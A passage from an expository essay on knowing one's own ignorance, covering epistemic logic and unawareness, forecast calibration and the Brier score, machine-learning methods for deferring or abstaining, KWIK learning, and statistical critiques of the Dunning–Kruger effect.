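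By positive introspection, he knows that he knows the tree isn't 0 inches tall. But he also knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he wouldn't know that it wasn't 0 inches. So he can infer that it isn't 1 inch tall. Now that he knows this, he can infer in the same way that it isn't 2 inches tall, and so on, until he knows that it isn't 100 inches tall, which is false. At least one of the argument's assumptions must therefore be wrong, and Williamson rejects positive introspection.

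Several philosophers reject other steps. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margins for error don't apply to all inexact knowledge, because in some cases the quantity couldn't easily have been different. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, resist the argument, as Dutant describes it, by separating perceptual knowledge, which has a margin for error, from reflective knowledge, which obeys positive introspection. Dutant objects that this makes "know" ambiguous.

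Dutant instead follows the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and ties the margin to Magoo's estimate rather than the tree's real height. If Magoo estimates 99 inches and the tree is 100, he can know that it isn't 101, which he couldn't know under Williamson's principle. On the new principle, Magoo's knowledge that he knows something is about his own estimate. He can't use it to rule out further heights, so he can't start the chain of inferences.

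This preserves positive introspection if Magoo always knows what his estimate is. But negative introspection also holds in Halpern's model, so Magoo always knows when he is ignorant and never has the second-order ignorance that Fine's theorem is about. Dutant thinks that people can also misjudge their own estimates, and that positive introspection can fail when they do. Neither version gives S4 much support as a description of people who are sometimes ignorant of their ignorance.

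### What survives without positive introspection

Williamson describes a row of three situations, in which a person can rule out every situation except his own and those next to it. Let p be true on the left and in the middle, but false on the right. On the left, he can rule out the right-hand situation, so he knows p. In the middle, he can't rule out anything, so he doesn't know p. When he is on the left, he can't tell whether he knows p, because he can't rule out being in the middle. He can't tell in the middle either, because he can't rule out being on the left. Since left and middle are the only situations he can't rule out when he is on the left, he knows there that he can't tell whether he knows p.

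So on the left, this person knows that he is second-order ignorant, which Fine's theorem rules out. Fan (2026), in *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance*, uses a more general kind of model to avoid Fine's collapse of all the higher orders into one. But Fan's counterexample, also with three situations, violates positive introspection in much the same way.

But the person on the left knows p and is only unsure whether he knows it, while Helen is ignorant and doesn't know that she is, which is Rumsfeld ignorance. Step 3 of the proof never used positive introspection. It needs only the assumptions that knowledge is true and that someone who knows two things together knows each of them. So Williamson's argument doesn't change Helen's case. Whether or not we accept positive introspection, she can't know that she is unknowingly ignorant about this particular dose.

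The result about whole subjects is different because its proof used positive introspection to carry Ruth's knowledge over into the situation where she knows about drug A. Without that step, Ruth can know that she is confidently wrong about some dose in the guide, as long as she doesn't know which. This seems right, and it counts in favour of Williamson's side.

### Asserting it, or betting on it

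Those who keep positive introspection can still allow people to assert things they can't know. *We Don’t Know We Don’t Know* develops a logic in which an assertion is justified if a proof of it exists, even if nobody ever comes to know the proof. There, "the nurse is ignorant of her ignorance" can be a justified assertion although the nurse can't know it. The paper concludes that Fine's limit is "an artefact of the formal system". However, it treats the asserter as an idealised figure, separate from the person whose knowledge is in question, and concedes that the situation would be puzzling if they were the same person. It therefore gives a better explanation of how an inspector could write the sentence in a report than of how the nurse could say it about herself.

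Probability is more useful to the nurse. Suppose she looks after 300 fridges, and each thermometer independently has a 1% chance of being stuck. The chance that at least one is stuck is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. So she should be about 95% confident that she is ignorant of some fridge's temperature without knowing it. That is a good reason to check the fridges with a second thermometer, whether or not her confidence amounts to knowledge.

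The probability that at least one thermometer is stuck depends on how the nurse calculates it. Williamson defines the probability of a claim on a person's evidence by treating everything she knows as certain. In the thermometer model, the nurse knows the temperature wherever the thermometer works. If three are stuck, only those three are in doubt, and the probability that at least one is stuck falls to 1 − 0.99³, about 3%. A nurse deciding whether to check the fridges should use the 95% figure, because she can't tell which readings give her knowledge.

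### Why Paul doesn't fit these models

Helen and the nurse have at least considered the question they are wrong about. Paul hasn't, and the models so far can't represent that, because their agents know every logical truth, including "either this woman needs less than the usual dose or she doesn't", a thought Paul has never had.

Economists became interested in this problem because people can't write contracts that cover possibilities they haven't foreseen. Someone who has a house built may not foresee that city regulations forbid the driveway he wants. Some economists hoped to model such people simply by dropping negative introspection, as the thermometer model does. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that this can't work. They proposed three axioms:

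- Plausibility: if an agent is unaware of something, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of a specific thing.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of something, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

All three seem right for Paul. He may know that there are things he has never thought of, but he can't know that the effect of weight is one of them, because then he would have thought of it.

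Suppose that Paul is unaware of p. By AU introspection, he is unaware that he is unaware of p. By plausibility, he then doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of p. But by KU introspection, "Paul doesn't know that he is unaware of p" is true in every possible situation. In the standard models, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation she can't rule out, so Paul must know this too, which is a contradiction. In these models, Paul therefore can't be unaware of p, and since p could be anything, he can't be unaware of anything.

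Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, replies that we shouldn't expect people with unawareness to know everything that is true in every situation, so an argument that assumes they do can't refute the standard models. This is a fair objection to the argument above, but Dekel and colleagues also give versions that don't need this assumption. In one, they assume only that a person who is aware of a claim knows obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. It follows that anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

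Fritz and Lederman have a different objection: some situations appear in a model only to represent what an agent can't rule out, and there is no reason for the three axioms to hold in those. If the axioms have to hold only in the situations the model is meant to describe, a standard model can include unawareness after all. But they also found a new problem. Suppose that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B, and that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A. In standard models, two claims are the same if they are true in the same situations. Paul is aware of the claim "the patient is in pain", which is then the same as "the patient is in pain, and either it is raining or it isn't", so he is aware of a logical truth. A logical truth is the negation of a contradiction, so he is also aware of a contradiction. That contradiction is the same claim as "this contradiction is true, and weight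 affects the dose", so he is aware that weight might affect the dose.

Fritz and Lederman distinguish three kinds of awareness: attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They would give up the principle about "A and B" for two of the three. This might fit the case of the pharmacist who overlooked Dora's paracetamol. But it is harder to see how Paul could consider "the patient is in pain, and weight affects the dose" without considering whether weight affects the dose.

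### Making room for Paul

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already suggested a way around the argument against unawareness in 1988. In their awareness logic, each situation comes with a list of the sentences that the agent is aware of. The agent *implicitly* knows whatever is true in all the situations she can't rule out, but she *explicitly* knows it only if the sentence is also on her list. "Either it is raining or it isn't" and "either weight affects the dose or it doesn't" are both true in every situation, but Paul's list can include the first without the second. He can therefore lack explicit knowledge of a logical truth, so the argument fails. But whoever builds the model has to decide what goes on the list, and the logic doesn't explain why Paul's list leaves out weight.

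Dekel and colleagues traced the problem to how standard models use situations. Each situation serves as both the modeller's and the agent's description of how things might be, although the modeller may have thought of things that the agent hasn't. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, therefore use several separate spaces of situations, some with richer vocabularies than others. Situations in a richer space specify whether the patient is in pain and whether weight affects the dose, while those in a poorer one specify only whether she is in pain.

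The real situation belongs to the rich space, but all the situations Paul considers belong to the poorer one. He can know that the patient is in pain, because that is true in all of them. The claim that weight affects the dose is neither true nor false in them, and the same goes for "Paul doesn't know that he is unaware of the effect of weight". So he can fail to know either claim and still know everything that holds throughout his own space.

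Probability helps Paul less than it helps the nurse, because he can't assign a probability to a claim that has never occurred to him. He can still think there is probably something about paracetamol he has never considered. That might be enough to make him open the prescribing guide, though he wouldn't know what to look for.

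## When does confidence show that a decision should be handed over?

Socrates left open what people should do when they are only partly sure. Whether a doctor who is 70% sure of a dose should prescribe it depends on who else could decide, how often that person is right, and how much trouble it is to ask. It also depends on how well her confidence matches her accuracy, because some people who say they are 70% sure are right 70% of the time and others only half the time. Weather forecasters worked out how to measure this, and computer scientists have used similar ideas to build systems that can pass a case to somebody else.

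### Three agents who are right equally often

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. They could be people or machines. With every answer, they state how likely they think it is to be right.

- A says 70% every time.
- B says 90% on 70 questions and gets 63 of them right. On the other 30 it says 23%, and gets 7 right.
- C says 99% every time.

B can give an answer that it rates as probably wrong because, when a question has many possible answers, even the best guess may be more likely wrong than right.

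An agent is well *calibrated* if, at each level of confidence it states, the share of its answers that are right matches that confidence. A is perfectly calibrated. B almost is, since 63 out of 70 is 90% and 7 out of 30 is just over 23%. C is badly calibrated, because only 70% of its "99%" answers are right.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to one's right answers than to one's wrong ones. We can measure it by repeatedly picking one right and one wrong answer at random and counting how often the right one has higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. B scores about 83%. A and C score 50%, which is chance level, because each gives all its answers the same confidence.

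A's kind of calibration takes little skill. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to carry any information. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated without ever looking at the sky.

Confidence can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. Imagine a bolder version of B whose confidence is 99% where B's is 90%, and 90% where B's is 23%. Both numbers are much too high, but the lower one still marks the doubtful questions. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives a real example from 85 forecasts of rain. When the stated chance was at least 80%, it rained only half the time, but when the stated chance was under 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecasts separated wetter occasions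 from drier ones, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

Researchers who study neural networks often use a measure called *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is 0 for A, about 0.001 for B and 0.29 for C, so the measure shows that C is poorly calibrated but barely distinguishes A from B. Wide bins can also hide miscalibration, because overconfidence about some answers in a bin cancels underconfidence about others.

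### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A gets 0.3² = 0.09 for each right answer and 0.7² = 0.49 for each wrong one, which averages to 0.21. B scores about 0.12 and C about 0.29. Brier's original version gives scores twice as large because it adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain".

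The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* explains them by comparing three sets of numbers. The first set is the agent's stated confidences. The second replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers that were right at that confidence, so C's 99% becomes 70%. The third uses the agent's overall success rate for every answer.

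*Reliability* is how much better the second set scores than the first. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so zero is best. *Resolution* is how much better the second set scores than the third, so it is higher when an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Uncertainty* is the score of the third set, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three agents.

| Agent | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
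|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.08 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The bold version of B has the same resolution as B but a reliability of 0.14, so it scores about 0.26. That is worse than A's score, even though A can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Choosing between them on this score alone might be a mistake, because the bold agent's fault is easier to fix. Zhu and Ebert note that we can correct reliability afterwards with statistics, but not resolution. If we keep records of the bold agent's answers, we can learn to read its "90%" as 23%. The same correction would make C equivalent to A.

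### Why it pays to state one's real confidence

A scoring rule is *proper* if an agent expects its best score when it states the confidence it really has. Suppose an agent thinks its answer has a probability q of being right, but states p. It then expects a Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent's choice of p doesn't affect the last term. The term (p − q)² is zero if the agent states its actual belief, q, and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. If the agent believes 70% and says so, its expected penalty is 0.21. The expected penalty is 0.25 if it hedges by saying 50%, and 0.30 if it claims to be certain.

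Squaring the differences keeps A from gaining by exaggerating. If we averaged the plain differences, A would expect a score of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and a lower, and so better, score of 0.30 for saying 100%. An exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers has a similar fault because it encourages people who don't know the answer to guess, and many tests of AI systems work this way.

Brier wanted a score that wouldn't tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". But a proper score only rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, and C may already be doing that. If C believes that each answer is 99% likely to be right, it expects a score of about 0.01 and would expect a worse one from stating any other number. It has no reason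 to change until it sees the 30 wrong answers. Helen, who is certain of her 30-kilogram cut-off, would also see no reason to state a lower confidence.

### The hand-over rule

An agent should hand a decision over if it expects fewer errors that way, after allowing for the cost of asking. Let c be its own chance of being right about a case and h the helper's. Let k be the cost of asking, measured in errors, so that k = 0.1 means that asking ten times is as bad as making one mistake. The agent should decide for itself only if

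1 − c ≤ (1 − h) + k

A decision-maker should keep a decision only if its own chance of error is no greater than the helper's chance of error plus a penalty for asking. This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an overdose is worse than too small a dose, we should compare expected harm instead.

Each agent can now ask a helper who is right 85% of the time, with no penalty for asking. Under the rule, an agent should keep a question only if it is at least 85% confident.

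- A is never that confident, so it hands over all 100 questions, and the helper gets 85 right.
- B keeps the 70 questions on which it is 90% confident and gets 63 right. It hands over the other 30, and the helper can expect to get 25.5 of them right. The total is 88.5.
- C is always more confident than that, so it keeps everything and gets 70 right.

B and the helper do better together than either would alone, while A adds nothing to what the helper could do alone. A is calibrated, so it knows that it will get about 30 questions wrong, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to tell which ones.

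Discrimination is more valuable when asking for help carries a large penalty. If each question handed to the helper counts as a fifth of an error, A should keep every question, because its 30% chance of error is now less than the helper's 15% plus the 20% penalty. A then goes back to 70 right answers. B should still hand over its 30 doubtful questions, which leaves it with the equivalent of 82.5 right answers after the penalty.

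Calibration matters too, because the agent has to compare its number with the helper's. The bold version of B never states a confidence below 90%, so it hands over nothing and gets 70 right, like C. If we use their records to correct both agents' confidence, the bold agent matches B and gets 88.5 right, and C matches A and gets 85 right.

So far we have assumed that the helper is equally good at every question. This is optimistic, since questions that are hard for B are often hard for other people too. Suppose the helper is right on only half of B's 30 doubtful questions. If B hands over the same 30 as before, the total falls to 63 + 15 = 78. Handing them over still helps, because B would have got only 7 of them right itself.

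But B may have made a different mistake by comparing its own chance of being right on each question with the helper's average. If the helper gets 85 of these 100 questions right, but only 15 of B's doubtful 30, it must get all of the other 70 right. B should then have handed those over too, for a total of 85, even though it felt sure about them. With a weaker helper that could answer only 5 of the doubtful 30, B should keep them, however unsure it is. B's doubt is evidence about its own ability, and to use the rule properly it also needs to know how good the helper is at this kind of question.

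### Systems that can decline to answer

The simplest machine-learning version of the hand-over rule leaves out the helper. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that can reject a pattern instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's rule as setting a fixed penalty for rejecting and abstaining whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher. The fixed penalty replaces the whole right-hand side of the hand-over rule. If it is 0.15 of an error, Chow's rule gives the same decisions for A, B and C as the hand-over rule did with the free helper.

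When it is hard to decide how heavily to penalize declining, one can instead choose how many questions the system should answer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines *coverage* as the fraction of cases a system answers, and *selective risk* as its average loss on those cases. If the system answers only above some confidence threshold, raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the system discriminates well, also lowers risk. B has a risk of 30% if it answers everything, but only 10% if it answers the 70 questions it is more confident about. A and C have a risk of about 30% at any coverage, because they can only skip questions at random.

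An agent that always ranked its right answers above its wrong ones could answer only the 70 it gets right and make no errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real systems fall short of this ideal. At 70% coverage, B falls short by 10 percentage points and A by 30. Rabanser and Papernot find that such shortfalls can come from unpredictable cases, a model that is too simple, poor ranking of answers, too little data, imperfect training, or new cases that differ from the old ones.

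Rabanser and Papernot also show why better calibration may not help. A correction that keeps answers in the same order of confidence doesn't change which ones the system accepts at a given coverage. In an experiment on photographs of 100 kinds of object, they tried temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) had recommended this method after finding that calibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer errors. Temperature scaling improved calibration in the experiment, but the shortfall hardly changed. They reduced the shortfall most by averaging five separately trained networks, which changed the order of the answers.

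The bold version of B gained 18.5 right answers from recalibration because it set its own threshold. When coverage is fixed at 70%, its inflated confidence does no harm, since it answers the same 70 questions as B. But someone has to choose 70%, usually by looking at how the agent did on earlier questions, and that check takes the place of calibration. An agent that has to decide for itself whether it is better than an 85% helper needs confidence that matches its accuracy.

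Risk and coverage also don't measure what happens to the cases the system declines. If 100 people each ask a question, a system can reach a very low risk by answering three easy ones and leaving the other 97 people without an answer.

### Learning where the helper errs

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) points out that whoever decides the cases a model declines makes mistakes too. It gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma and is bad at detecting a type without pigment. With a reject option, the model would hand such cases over to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting this type, the model should answer despite its doubts. Similarly, if the person who takes over is biased against some group, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

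They call their approach *learning to defer* and prove that the reject option is a special case of it. If the helper's expected loss is the same on every case, the two methods have the same objective except for the size of the penalty for passing. If that loss varies, a system with only a reject option can make B's mistake of treating the helper as equally good at everything.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors count equally and asking carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the system's probability for its own best answer is no higher than the expert's probability of being right on that case. This is the hand-over rule with k = 0, applied one case at a time. They also allow for a penalty for asking, which can differ from case to case.

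To train such a system, they add "defer" to its list of possible answers. On each training example, the system is rewarded for putting more weight on the correct answer and, if the expert got that example right, for putting more weight on "defer". Training therefore requires a record of the expert's past decisions, but nobody has to explain in advance where the expert is weak.

The system can also change what it learns to suit the expert. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of cases, with an expert who is always right about the larger group. The model can only draw a straight line between two classes. If it learns by itself, it fits one line to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. If it learns together with the expert, it can leave the larger group to the expert and use its line for the smaller one. B could similarly study the subjects its helper is bad at, even if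 they are a small part of the test.

Most of this work treats the helper's ability as fixed, although people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built systems that account for the expert's changing accuracy. One version uses a case's position in the session, and another also uses the expert's recent record.

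The researchers tested the methods with simulated experts, some of which copied the ups and downs of real people labelling photographs. For one labeller, whose accuracy fell sharply partway through, the version that used recent results raised the combined accuracy of person and machine from 90.4% to 93.7%. On chest X-rays, a standard measure of discrimination rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's tiredness to make the methods easier to tell apart. The gain on photographs is better evidence, because it was about as large when they replayed the labellers' real answers.

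Most of the improvement on the photographs came from learning the usual pattern of tiredness. Hiding the expert's recent results from the system lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Those results mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, because the system then had no other evidence of the change.

The system observes the expert's performance only on the cases it hands over. If it classifies the expert as tired and stops deferring, it can't detect when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the related problem of experts whose reliability changes over time. This gives C another reason to worry, because an agent that never asks can't learn that the helper would have done better.

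### Be accurate or say "I don't know"

All these methods accept some mistakes. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set a stricter standard, usually shortened to KWIK. For each question, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome. One inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a limit set beforehand. The learner can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, because otherwise it could meet the standard by never answering.

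Li and colleagues show why this is useful with an agent that repeatedly chooses between three routes whose costs it has to learn. An agent that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses estimates that the middle route costs 13 and the other two cost 14. It never tests those guesses, just as Alcibiades never investigates what he thinks he knows, so it always takes the middle route and doesn't find out that the top one costs only 12. A KWIK learner detects that it can't yet predict the cost of one stretch of the top route, so it tries that route once and discovers the lower cost.

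Their example of a bar shows how a learner can know what it knows. One regular, the troublemaker, starts a fight on every visit unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who these two people are. With four regulars, Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee, there are twelve possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. Suppose a fight breaks out on a night when only Ann and Bob are in. Then the troublemaker must be Ann or Bob, and the peacemaker must be Cal or Dee, which leaves four pairs.

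If Ann, Cal and Dee come in the next night, none of the four remaining pairs would lead to a fight, so the owner can safely predict peace. If only Ann and Cal come in, some pairs would lead to a fight and others wouldn't, so the owner should say "I don't know". Whatever happens that night will eliminate at least one pair. With ten regulars there are 90 pairs, so the owner will have to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. If the owner instead memorised the outcome for each possible group of customers, they might have to say it 1,024 times.

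A KWIK learner, which must never make a mistake, may have to say "I don't know" very often. For some rules that combine n yes-or-no conditions, the number of times it may have to say so grows like 2^(n/2), while a learner that guesses can succeed after at most n + 1 mistakes. With 40 conditions, that is roughly a million "I don't know" answers compared with at most 41 mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners between these extremes, which may make a few mistakes in order to say "I don't know" less often. In a hospital, the right balance would depend on how dangerous the mistakes are and how long a patient can wait.

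### Cases unlike any before

Each method relies on a different assumption about cases it hasn't seen:

| Method | When it answers | What it assumes about new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option | When its expected cost of error is no higher than a fixed cost of rejecting | Its probabilities are right for them |
| Threshold based on risk and coverage | When its confidence is above the threshold | They resemble the cases used to set the threshold |
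| Learning to defer | When it is more likely than the helper to be right on this case | They, and the helper's mistakes, follow the patterns seen in training |
| KWIK | When it can work out an accurate answer from what it has observed | The truth is one of the possibilities it started with |

Stronger guarantees also depend on these assumptions. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets thresholds that guarantee both how often a system answers and how much risk it runs when it does. But it requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If all the light patients arrive after the hospital has set its thresholds, the cases aren't exchangeable.

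Unawareness breaks these assumptions. Suppose Paul, who has never considered that weight could matter, prescribes paracetamol for 100 adults, two of whom are very light. He gives everyone the usual dose, says he is 98% sure each time, and is right 98 times, so he is perfectly calibrated. He does better by keeping all the cases than by handing them all to a helper who is right 85% of the time on every kind of patient. But he is wrong about both light patients, and he is as confident about them as about the others. If he moves to a ward where half the patients are that light, he will still say he is 98% sure but will be right only half the time.

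Rabanser and Papernot found a similar problem in image classifiers. They tested them on increasingly distorted photographs and, for cancer detection, on tissue images from a different hospital system than the training images. As the new images became less like the training images, the classifiers fell further short of the ideal, and their confidence became a worse guide to which answers to accept. The researchers describe such classifiers as "over-confidently wrong".

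One partial remedy is to check calibration separately for many groups of cases, a requirement known as *multicalibration*. Paul would fail this check on his prescriptions for patients under 50 kilograms. Rabanser and Papernot discuss a 2025 result showing that if a second predictor can find an agent's mistakes better than the agent's own confidence does, that confidence is wrong for some group of cases. So a hospital could search Paul's record for patterns without knowing which group to look for. The search would still need each patient's weight, or something closely related to it, and the weight may be missing, as in Dora's case.

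KWIK learning avoids part of the problem, because its guarantee holds for questions in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. But it can fail if the truth is not on the learner's list of possibilities. Suppose fights in the bar happen whenever football is on television, but the owner has thought only about who is there. After the fight between Ann and Bob, the owner will confidently predict no fight on a night with Ann, Cal and Dee, and will be wrong if football is on.

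A real owner would hear the fight, but a KWIK learner observes the outcome only when it says "I don't know", so it wouldn't find out about this mistake. If later observations contradict every pair on its list, it will at least discover that the list was incomplete. But Li and colleagues want the limit on saying "I don't know" to hold even when the truth isn't on the list, and they accept that the answers then "need not be accurate". In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relax the assumption that the truth is on the list to allow for learners that can only approximate it, and find that learning can then be much slower, even for simple problems.

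Paul could also hand over a few cases at random, including ones he feels sure about, much as Mou and colleagues suggest for a system that rarely defers. If a pharmacist who knows the rule checked ten of his 100 prescriptions, the chance of including at least one of the two light patients would be about 19%. The checks would probably miss both patients, but if they continue, Paul will probably learn from one eventually that weight matters.

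## Are the least competent the most overconfident?

Helen is wrong about the dose and certain that she is right. Many people would guess that she is a poor doctor, because they have heard of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do worst at something overestimate themselves the most. If the usual explanation of the effect is correct, the people Socrates worried about, who think they know what they don't, are mainly the least competent. Psychologists agree that the pattern exists but disagree about its cause. When researchers ask how sure people are of each answer, poor performers are usually less confident than good ones.

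### Jokes, grammar and logic

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reported four studies of Cornell University students. In the first, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The other three used tests of grammar or logic. Afterwards the students estimated how they ranked among their peers and, in the grammar and logic studies, how many questions they had got right. Students in the bottom quarter were on average at the 12th percentile, meaning they did better than about 12% of the others, but they put themselves at the 62nd. Students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low.

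Kruger and Dunning attribute poor performers' overconfidence to a "dual burden". Judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one, so someone who lacks that knowledge will make mistakes and also fail to see them. The explanation doesn't cover every skill. A bad golfer can see where the ball lands, and most people realise that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs, because they wouldn't know where to start.

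To test this explanation, the researchers had students from the top and bottom quarters mark five classmates' papers a few weeks after the grammar test. The bottom group's marks matched the real scores less closely, with an average correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.66 for the top group. The bottom group also didn't lower their estimates of themselves after seeing better papers than their own.

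The second test used ten puzzles about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. The bottom quarter thought they had solved an average of 5.5, but had solved only 0.3. Half of all the students then had a ten-minute lesson in the right method and looked at their answers again. In the bottom quarter, the trained students lowered their average estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

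This shows that the students could recognise their mistakes once they knew the method, much as Meno's slave boy recognised his by counting squares. It is weaker evidence about why they had overestimated themselves more than other students had, because a lesson in the right method, rather like an answer key, would correct anybody's estimate. The lesson also helped the top quarter, who had all solved every puzzle and raised their estimates after it.

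### If everybody guessed seven out of ten

Suppose four people take a ten-question test, and none of them has any idea how it went. Each guesses 7.

| Real score | Guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | −1 |

As in Kruger and Dunning's studies, the worst performer overestimates the most and the best slightly underestimates, even though all four people have equally little insight into how well they did. The pattern appears because we subtracted each person's score from the same guess, 7, which was unrelated to the scores. The worst performer's error is larger than the best performer's because 7 is higher than the average score of 5. If everybody had guessed 3, the best performer would have made the largest error.

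A quiz about Covid produced a very similar result. According to *Self-Illusion and Medical Expertise in the Era of COVID-19*, people who took it rated their knowledge at 6.88 out of 10 on average, and their ratings were unrelated to how much they knew. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, discuss the results of 2,043 hospital visitors. The bottom quarter got about 35% of the questions right and the top quarter about 55%, but the average self-rating was close to 7 at every level. If we treat a rating of 7 as 70%, the bottom quarter overestimated themselves by about 35 points and the top quarter by about 15.

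This is a form of *regression to the mean*. When two measurements are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Luck adds to the problem. Suppose two equally able students both expect 5 out of 10, but one gets 3 through bad luck and the other gets 7 through good luck. We would count the first as a poor performer who overestimates herself and the second as a good performer who underestimates himself. Researchers can avoid this by ranking people on one set of questions and measuring their errors in self-assessment on another. But that wouldn't remove the pattern in the table, which doesn't depend on luck.

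*Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) argued that the Dunning–Kruger effect is explained by regression to the mean together with most people's tendency to rate themselves above average. When either factor was statistically removed, low scorers no longer misjudged themselves more than high scorers did.

Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, replied that calling the pattern "regression" doesn't explain why people's estimates follow their scores so loosely. He also reported that correcting for unreliable test scores made little difference, and that students' estimates didn't improve when they could win $100 for getting their score exactly right. So luck and carelessness probably aren't the whole explanation, but the four people in the table produced the pattern without either.

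*Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees*, a more recent defence, found that autistic employees judged their own performance more accurately than other employees did, and argued that a statistical artefact would have affected both groups equally. This doesn't follow if one group is simply less optimistic. If our four people had all guessed 5 instead of 7, their guesses would have been closer on average to their actual scores, but they wouldn't have had any more insight.

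If the hospital visitors meant that they would get 70% of the questions right, those in the bottom quarter were badly mistaken about themselves. The statistical objection is only that their mistake doesn't show they had less insight than anybody else.

### Sensitivity, efficiency and bias

A single guess about a total score is a poor measure of insight because it can be right by luck. The hospital visitors also said how certain they were of each answer, and the poorest performers were considerably less certain than the best. They seem to have had some sense of their ignorance that their overall ratings didn't show. Researchers who ask about each answer can measure three things.

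*Metacognitive sensitivity*, which the previous section called discrimination, is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. We should expect poor performers to have less of it, because someone who is mostly guessing has little basis for rating those guesses. *Metacognitive efficiency* adjusts for this by comparing a person's sensitivity with their performance on the task.

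Suppose Nora and Sam solve puzzles that each have two possible solutions, one on the left and one on the right. Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell two kinds of thing apart, measures their performance as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is how often a person picks the left solution when it is correct, and F is how often they pick it when it is wrong. The function z converts each share to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If Nora's shares are 84% and 16%, her d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2, and if Sam's are 69% and 31%, his is about 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

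Researchers then work out the d′ that would produce each person's confidence ratings if that person had used all the available evidence in making them. They call this *meta-d′* and use it to measure sensitivity. Suppose it is 1 for both Nora and Sam, so they are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, which is 0.5 for Nora and 1 for Sam. So although Nora is better at the puzzles, Sam makes fuller use of what he knows when he judges his answers.

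*Metacognitive bias* is a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. Researchers measure it by averaging two numbers: a person's average confidence in right answers and their average confidence in wrong answers. If they averaged all the ratings together, good performers would look more confident just because they had more right answers to be confident about.

If poor performers only have lower sensitivity, the dual burden is real but not very surprising. If they also have lower efficiency, they are worse at judging their answers even after we allow for how little they know. If they are arrogant as well as ignorant, as in the popular version of the effect, they should have a higher bias.

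### Three large tests

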